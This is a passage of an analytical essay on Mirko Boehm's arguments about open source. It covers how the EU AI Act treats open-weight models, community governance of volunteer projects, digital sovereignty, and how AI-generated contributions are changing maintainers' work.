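Some of the uncertainty that Boehm complained about has gone, now that the Commission has published its guidelines and the Code of Practice is final. But *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a later guide from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, still describes it as difficult to know when the rules apply. Its writers built an interactive application to help developers find out.

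The high-risk rules have moved. Osborne gave August 2026 and August 2027 as their starting dates, which was correct when he wrote. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, these are the dates now in force:

| Date | What applies |
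|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of those already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions, and the marking of AI-generated content by certain systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
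| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I |

By October 2026 only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the changes more cosmetic than real and thought Brussels had only gained more time. For developers deciding what to build, the delay postpones the consequences of a mistake but does not make mistakes much less likely.

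Article 25(4), as adopted in 2024, is also ambiguous, though Boehm did not mention it. Anyone who supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and help to give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. Article 53 therefore does not require the publisher of an open model to prepare information for downstream companies, but on a literal reading Article 25(4) still requires a written agreement with each one that builds a high-risk system. Such agreements seem unworkable for a model that thousands of strangers can download.

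### Three releases compared

The three tests give quite different results for the same release. Suppose three developers each release a model free of charge. One company publishes the weights and the usual documentation under a standard open-source licence but keeps its data and training code secret. A second company publishes its weights under a licence that forbids commercial use. A research consortium publishes everything, including the data, for a model above the 10²⁵ threshold.

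| Release | OSAID | MOF | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, no data or training code | Fails | Class III | Exempt from two of the four model duties |
| Licence forbids commercial use | Fails | No class | No exemption |
| Everything open, above the threshold | Passes | Class I | No exemption, and extra duties for systemic risk |

The secretive first company gets more relief from the AI Act than the consortium, which has released everything. This makes more sense if lawmakers based the exemption on how much harm a model could do than if they meant to reward openness, because publishing the training data doesn't make a powerful model less dangerous. The OSAID and the MOF don't measure danger, so doing well on either is no evidence that a model is safe to release.

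### Does Boehm's supply-chain argument fit AI models?

Boehm argued in the debate over the CRA that the company selling a finished product should be responsible for the general-purpose components inside it. He does not seem to have said the same about AI models, so applying the argument to them is an inference.

In some ways this logic fits AI models even better than software libraries. The publisher of a general-purpose model can't know whether a stranger will use it to summarise recipes or to reject job applicants. The recruitment company chose the model and knows what it will be used for. It can also test the model on realistic applications, and it has paying customers. The AI Act follows the same logic for high-risk systems. Its definition of a provider closely resembles the CRA's definition of a manufacturer, so the company that markets the ranking program under its own name has to manage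 the risks and show that the program complies, even if someone else trained the model.

Other open-source advocates made a similar case while lawmakers were negotiating the Act. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* presented a joint paper with Creative Commons, Hugging Face, Open Future and others, which EleutherAI published as *supporting OS in the AIAct*. The coalition asked lawmakers to clarify that developing open-source AI components together and putting them in public repositories would not bring developers under the Act. It called for proportionate requirements, not a full exemption, for "foundation models", roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose models.

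The argument is weaker when the downstream company can't do what Boehm expected of it. The dashboard supplier that finds a bug in ThreadWeaver can read the code and fix it. If the ranking program marks down applicants with foreign names, the recruitment company can detect this by testing and may be able to reduce it by fine-tuning, but without the training data it may never learn the cause. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, most European organisations that adopt open-weight models must also either hire scarce machine-learning engineers or patch together tools from other suppliers. Boehm would presumably reply that the company could choose a different model, but it can choose well only if publishers disclose enough to compare models. This is a reason to require publishers to disclose some information, and Article 53(2) removes the disclosure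 duty that would help the recruitment company most.

Fine-tuning a model doesn't usually transfer its provider's duties to the company that fine-tunes it, either. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning all of Apertus on a billion tokens would take about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a five-thousandth of that threshold. The recruitment company would be responsible for its ranking program, and the model's publisher would keep whatever duties the Act gives it for the model.

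A more serious difficulty is that Boehm's scheme depends on a product maker between the component and the public, and some harms don't involve one. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can download the weights, run them at home, and fine-tune away many of the publisher's safeguards. The publisher also can't recall the weights once people have copied them, whereas KDE can at least release a repaired ThreadWeaver and expect careful users to install it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on advanced open-weight models, therefore proposes tiers of release that depend on risk assessment and demonstrated safety. The assessment has to happen before the release, so only the publisher can do it.

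Boehm defended upstream projects partly by arguing that most could not afford security staff. But training a model above the systemic-risk threshold costs millions of euros, so its publisher can probably afford to test it and may well have more money than the recruitment company. A university group that publishes a small model is much closer to the volunteers Boehm had in mind.

His argument therefore seems right for harms that depend on how a company uses a model, but wrong for dangerous abilities that anyone can use as soon as they download it. For software, he held that people's duties should depend on what they do, and that releasing open-source code should never in itself create obligations to unknown users. These principles rarely conflict when the release is a library for scheduling jobs. But releasing a sufficiently capable model may be the most dangerous thing anyone does with it,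 in which case he would have to give up one of the principles.

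## Community governance, AI and digital sovereignty

Community governance means the rules and habits by which an open-source project makes decisions and shares authority. Boehm studied it as a researcher years before he connected it with AI in December 2026, when he wrote of a "triangle of AI, governance and digital sovereignty" in *Navigating AI and Digital Sovereignty Through Open Governance*. Governance is central to his argument. He thinks AI will change how projects run themselves, and that organisations and countries can't control the software they depend on unless they know how to take part in running it.

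### How volunteer projects acquire rules

In a paper for the Journal of Open Law, Technology and Society, Boehm studied three volunteer communities: KDE, Wikimedia (the movement behind Wikipedia) and the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for software freedom. He interviewed 16 founders and long-standing leaders about their convictions and their communities' rules and conflicts.

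He divided a community's growth into three stages. At first a few people who know each other settle questions as they come up. With about 20 to 50 active contributors this no longer works, and the group debates each disagreement until it reaches some resolution. Communities of more than about 100 tend to have working groups, contested elections and official representatives. Several interviewees said the first stage ended when they realised they no longer knew every contributor personally. KDE's core developers retreated to private, invitation-only mailing lists, which one interviewee felt contradicted the project's commitment to openness.

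Volunteers are hard to govern because a majority can't make anyone carry out its decision. If KDE's members voted to rewrite ThreadWeaver and its maintainer disagreed, she could ignore the vote. Communities therefore prefer consensus, and many follow the rule that whoever does the work decides. By convention, KDE e.V. may not interfere in technical decisions. It admits only individuals as full members, so a company can pay a supporting fee but gets no vote.

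Boehm found that the people who wrote community rules usually thought them unnecessary and were writing for a community that didn't want them. The rules therefore often stayed vague or unwritten, which made it harder for newcomers to join and easier for veterans to block changes. The FSFE announced a code of conduct to its coordinators in May 2016, and few people objected. When an almost unchanged text circulated in October, it drew more than 200 emails in two weeks, and the organisation took another year to adopt it. The FSFE's formal structure also no longer matched its daily work. In May 2017 it had 27 full members, about a third of whom had not been active in the previous six months. The full members controlled the budget, while a wider team coordinated most of the activity.

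His advice was to write explicit rules on purpose, and to design them to protect contributors' authority over their own work.

As a former KDE board member, Boehm presumably found it easier to get candid interviews and notice conventions that an outsider would miss. But he was also interpreting rules that he and some of his interviewees had written. He acknowledged that the findings reflect the participants' views and his own, and that they cannot be generalised. All three communities succeeded, and all 16 interviewees stayed long enough to become leaders. Their accounts can therefore explain how veterans understand the rules, but are weak evidence of how many newcomers gave up or whether written rules would have kept them.

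A much larger study gives some support for the later stages. Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source*, compared the first and latest versions of the governance files of 637 GitHub projects. Their software extracted the roles in each file, the actions it covered, and words such as "must" and "may". They then counted the distinct items and used entropy to measure how evenly the text was spread over them. A file with ten rules, eight about maintainers and two about contributors, has an entropy of about 0.72 bits, while an even split would give 1 bit.

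Projects added roles and actions over time, and their rules became more evenly spread. They mostly added and refined responsibilities without becoming stricter or more lenient in tone. This fits Boehm's account of growing specialisation but can't test his main finding, because projects with only unwritten rules have no file to analyse. Noori and colleagues also note that most projects, including some very successful ones such as Linux, are still run by their founders. Growth may increase the need for coordination without leading to shared authority.

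### Standards and economic value

In two studies for EU bodies, Boehm and the economist Knut Blind examined open source from outside its communities. For their report on standard setting, they reviewed earlier research, conducted case studies and ran a survey. They concluded that standards bodies and open-source projects can complement each other, although no single form of cooperation suits every case. Patents are one obstacle. If a standard requires a patented technique and the owner charges for each copy, a project that lets anyone copy its software can't count the copies or collect the fees.

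This matters more now that harmonised standards are meant to support the CRA and the AI Act. Many of these standards describe how to manage risk or handle vulnerabilities, so patents are probably a smaller problem for them than for, say, mobile network standards. Getting open-source developers onto standards committees may be harder. The committees expect delegates who can speak for an organisation, and in Boehm's account, communities tend to appoint such representatives only once they are large. A small project may have nobody with the authority to attend, even if thousands of products contain its code.

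The larger study with Blind and others estimated that open source added between €65 billion and €95 billion to the EU's GDP in 2018, when companies in the EU invested about €1 billion in it. The researchers counted the code changes contributed by each country's developers and estimated how that number related to GDP. They also ran a survey and case studies. The estimate gives lawmakers a reason to avoid standards that drive contributors away, since the loss could be far larger than the contributors' own budgets. But the estimate depends heavily on the statistical model. Countries with many skilled programmers would probably have both higher GDP and more open-source contributions even if neither caused the other.

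### Does taking part bring sovereignty?

The European Commission published an open-source strategy on 3 June 2026 as part of a package on technological sovereignty. The strategy aims to promote European open alternatives to proprietary non-EU products in critical domains, according to the Commission's *The EU Open Source Strategy*. Sachiko Muto, who chairs OpenForum Europe and is one of Boehm's former co-authors, was wary, recalling in *The EU Open Source Policy* (2026) earlier high-level endorsements of open source that had disappointing outcomes.

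In the abstract of a conference talk that March, *Does FOSS Buy Sovereignty?*, Boehm (2026) had rejected the assumption behind such policies that adopting free software is enough to gain sovereignty. He argued that sovereignty comes from technical capacity and influence in the community, and that "copyright ownership matters less than developmental participation". He added that some international collaboration strengthens a country's independence, and called this "interdependent autonomy". A country that has its own experts in a shared global project depends on others, but it understands the code and helps decide where the project goes. If it built everything alone, it would have full control, but the software might be worse and too expensive to maintain.

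Suppose a government moves its ministries to an open-source office suite but contributes nothing to its development. Boehm is right that this government is less sovereign than its announcement would suggest. The licence alone gives it some protection, because no supplier can switch off its copies or raise the licence fee, and it can hire a different company for support. But it has no say if the developers drop a feature that its tax offices need, and without engineers who know the code, it can make little practical use of its right to change the software.

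The government could fix much of this by paying a contractor who works upstream, instead of employing the developers itself. But public buyers often don't look for such contractors. OpenForum Europe's *The EU Open Source Policy Summit 2026* (2026) reports that procurement policies often fail to recognise contributions to shared infrastructure, and that speakers wanted such contributions to count alongside price.

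Boehm plays down the licence too much in his abstract. In October 2024, the Linux kernel project removed about a dozen developers with apparent ties to Russia from its list of maintainers, citing compliance requirements. Their years of participation did not protect their positions, but the licence still allowed them, like everyone else, to use, change and share the code. Influence in a project depends on other people's consent and on the laws those people live under, so a country that relies on "interdependent autonomy" needs the licence as a fallback. Boehm is more careful in his December post, where he accepts that control over software requires both an open licence and a part in governance.

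His view of ownership also suits his employer. Linux Foundation Europe is affiliated with an American foundation, and would look less useful to EU policymakers if sovereignty meant European ownership. That doesn't make him wrong, and people with other affiliations also stress skills. Le Pape, Gates and colleagues (2026), in *EU's Digital Sovereignty Depends On Investment In Open Source And Talent*, argue that Europe is falling behind the United States and China, which are investing billions in open digital infrastructure.

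### An open model without an open community

Boehm does not seem to have applied this argument to AI models, so the following test is an inference from his criteria. In his December post he asks whether an organisation can "influence, safeguard, and adapt what you depend on". A public employment service, for example, might build its job-matching program on a model whose developer publishes the weights under a permissive licence but accepts no outside contributions.

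The service can safeguard its access by running a copy of the model on its own computers, and it can adapt the model by fine-tuning it. But it has no influence over the next version and can't send improvements upstream. When the developer releases a better model, the service has to repeat its fine-tuning and testing or keep the old one, much like a company with a private fork. By Boehm's standard, it has adopted the model passively, however generous the licence is.

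A closed development process isn't always such a problem. The developers of SQLite, a small database found in most phones, generally don't accept outside code either, but a competent team could read the source and maintain its own version if the developers stopped. Few organisations could retrain a large model, and without the data and training code they may not even know how. The employment service is therefore dependent mainly because it couldn't maintain the model without its developer, and a seat on the developer's committee would only partly help. This supports Boehm's emphasis on technical capacity more than his emphasis on participation. For AI, capacity also includes computing power and data, which a government can't get just by participating in a project.

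### What the 2026 survey can and cannot show

Boehm's December post discusses the fifth annual report on open source in Europe, which he wrote with Grzegorzewska. The report draws on a survey of 367 European organisations and ten interviews, and was sponsored by NeoNephos, a cloud-software initiative hosted by Linux Foundation Europe itself. The headline result of the Linux Foundation's *2026 State of Open Source Europe* (2026) is that 94% of organisations call digital sovereignty a strategic priority. Boehm contrasts Europe's technical contribution with its weak governance. Europeans make almost 40% of the changes to critical projects such as OpenStack and Kubernetes, which run large cloud services, but 31% of the organisations have no formal open-source governance. "Governance" here means an organisation's own policies for using and contributing to open source, whereas his earlier paper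 was about how projects govern themselves.

Organisations with advanced governance reported €4.60 of benefit for every euro they spent on open source, and those with none reported €3.60. The survey can't show that better governance caused this difference, because company size could explain all of it. In a hypothetical case where governance has no effect, large companies might get €5 back per euro and small ones €3, perhaps because large companies reuse the same code in more products. If 80% of the organisations with advanced governance were large, and only 30% of those without governance were, the averages would be €4.60 and €3.60.

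Causation could also run the other way, since a company that already profits from open source has more reason to set up an office to manage it. The benefits are also presumably respondents' own estimates, and someone who runs a governance programme might be inclined to overestimate them. Tracking the same organisations before and after they introduced governance would provide much better evidence.

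The survey also covers private forks, which Boehm has long told companies to avoid. In his post he reports that 48% of organisations keep them and that a typical organisation with forks spends 311 hours per release cycle "keeping its fork patched". The singular "fork" is misleading, because Smith (2026), in *311 Hours Per Release, 1,400 Fixes Upstream*, reports that the 311 hours cover an average of 9.5 forks, or about 33 hours each. Of the organisations with forks, 28% can't track the cost.

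Boehm adds that the organisations that fork most heavily average close to 3,000 hours. They may simply be the biggest organisations. In a separate survey, the Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* found that maintaining forks takes 147 hours per release cycle for organisations with fewer than 250 employees and 11,152 hours for those with more than 5,000.

He calls forking "a trap" and compares these costs with returns of 3.3 times the cost for contributing code upstream and 2.5 times for other contributions to the community. Both figures are lower than the 3.6 that organisations without governance report for open source overall. They still suggest that contributing is worthwhile, but they don't show that it returns more than using the software without contributing. A company that contributed its changes upstream also wouldn't save all 311 hours, because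 its engineers would have to prepare each change for review and the maintainers might reject it.

Still, the advice seems sound for ordinary fixes, and regulation now adds to the pressure to follow it. Smith describes how Ericsson got rid of its private forks to meet its CRA obligations and sent more than 1,400 dependency updates and security fixes upstream. Ericsson's example shows that a company can do this, but it comes from a case study by OpenSSF, which promotes this approach, and a large telecoms company with many engineers is not typical.

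### How AI changes what contributors do

Boehm makes his main claim about AI in one sentence of the December post, writing that it is "destined to dramatically alter community governance in the coming years" by changing what people focus on when they contribute.

His older paper suggests how this might happen, although the connection is an inference. In the communities he studied, people earned influence by contributing, and those who "only talk" had little. That works as long as contributing takes effort, because someone who has spent three weekends on a fix has shown skill and commitment. An AI agent can now write a plausible fix in minutes. The scarce work then becomes choosing what to build, checking the code and taking responsibility for it. A project that lets whoever does the work decide would have to settle whether reviewing counts as much as writing, and whether someone who submits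 fifty generated changes has earned any say.

Maintainers already report that their work is shifting towards review. In October 2026 the Linux Foundation published a survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Its main sponsor was Red Hat, which sells open-source software. According to the Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, 59% of maintainers have seen contributions increase since generative AI arrived. They estimate that 25% of incoming pull requests (proposed code changes) are low-quality "AI slop", or 31% in projects with more than 50 contributors. Carter, in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, adds that 64% of maintainers of large projects say AI-assisted contributions have made reviews longer, and that burnout has replaced code quality as their main concern.

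These are maintainers' impressions, and a sample of 234 leaves few people in each subgroup. Slop is also hard to distinguish from ordinary bad code. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* that six in ten contributors say they check AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it. Maintainers and contributors could both be telling the truth, since people who submit large amounts of unchecked code are unlikely to fill in a survey about it.

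AI also helps reviewers. Zorz reports that three in four maintainers use it to vet submissions, and that those who do say it cuts review time by more than 40%. If each review takes 40% less time, a maintainer can handle about 67% more submissions in the same hours. If submissions grow by more than that, she spends more time on review than before, and a smaller increase is enough if the extra submissions are harder to judge. Carter describes changes that look clean at first glance but ignore how the rest of the project works, and such changes take the longest to reject.

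Rudra (2026), in *Red Hat Funded a Report*, reports that 35% of projects have a formal policy permitting AI contributions, and Zorz reports that another one in ten ban them. The rest have no policy or are still writing one. Without rules, maintainers often rely on contributors they already know. Boehm's interviewees would recognise the problem, because they had joined communities that trusted newcomers and let them make mistakes. Boehm described how the German Wikipedia later began reviewing edits before publication, which made new contributors feel less welcome. Projects may now do the same to protect themselves from AI slop, and shut out the beginners whom AI has helped to take part. His old advice to write the rules down early seems even better now, because newcomers can follow a rule about disclosing AI use more easily than they can get to know a maintainer.

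Worthless AI-generated submissions may not remain a problem. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said in 2025 that worthless AI-generated vulnerability reports were overwhelming the project. By April 2026, Zorz reports, he said these had stopped and curl was receiving more and more very good reports, almost all written with AI's help. Better tools could therefore improve the reports but leave maintainers with even more of them to handle, since they can't discard good ones.

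AI could also weaken Boehm's economic case against private forks. Much of those 311 hours goes into fitting old changes to new versions, which coding agents can increasingly do. If this work shrinks enough, a company may prefer to keep its own copy rather than wait for an overworked maintainer. The company would still have no influence over the project, and would have to check the agent's work. A government that relied on a foreign company's AI to maintain its forks would be replacing its existing dependence with dependence on that company.
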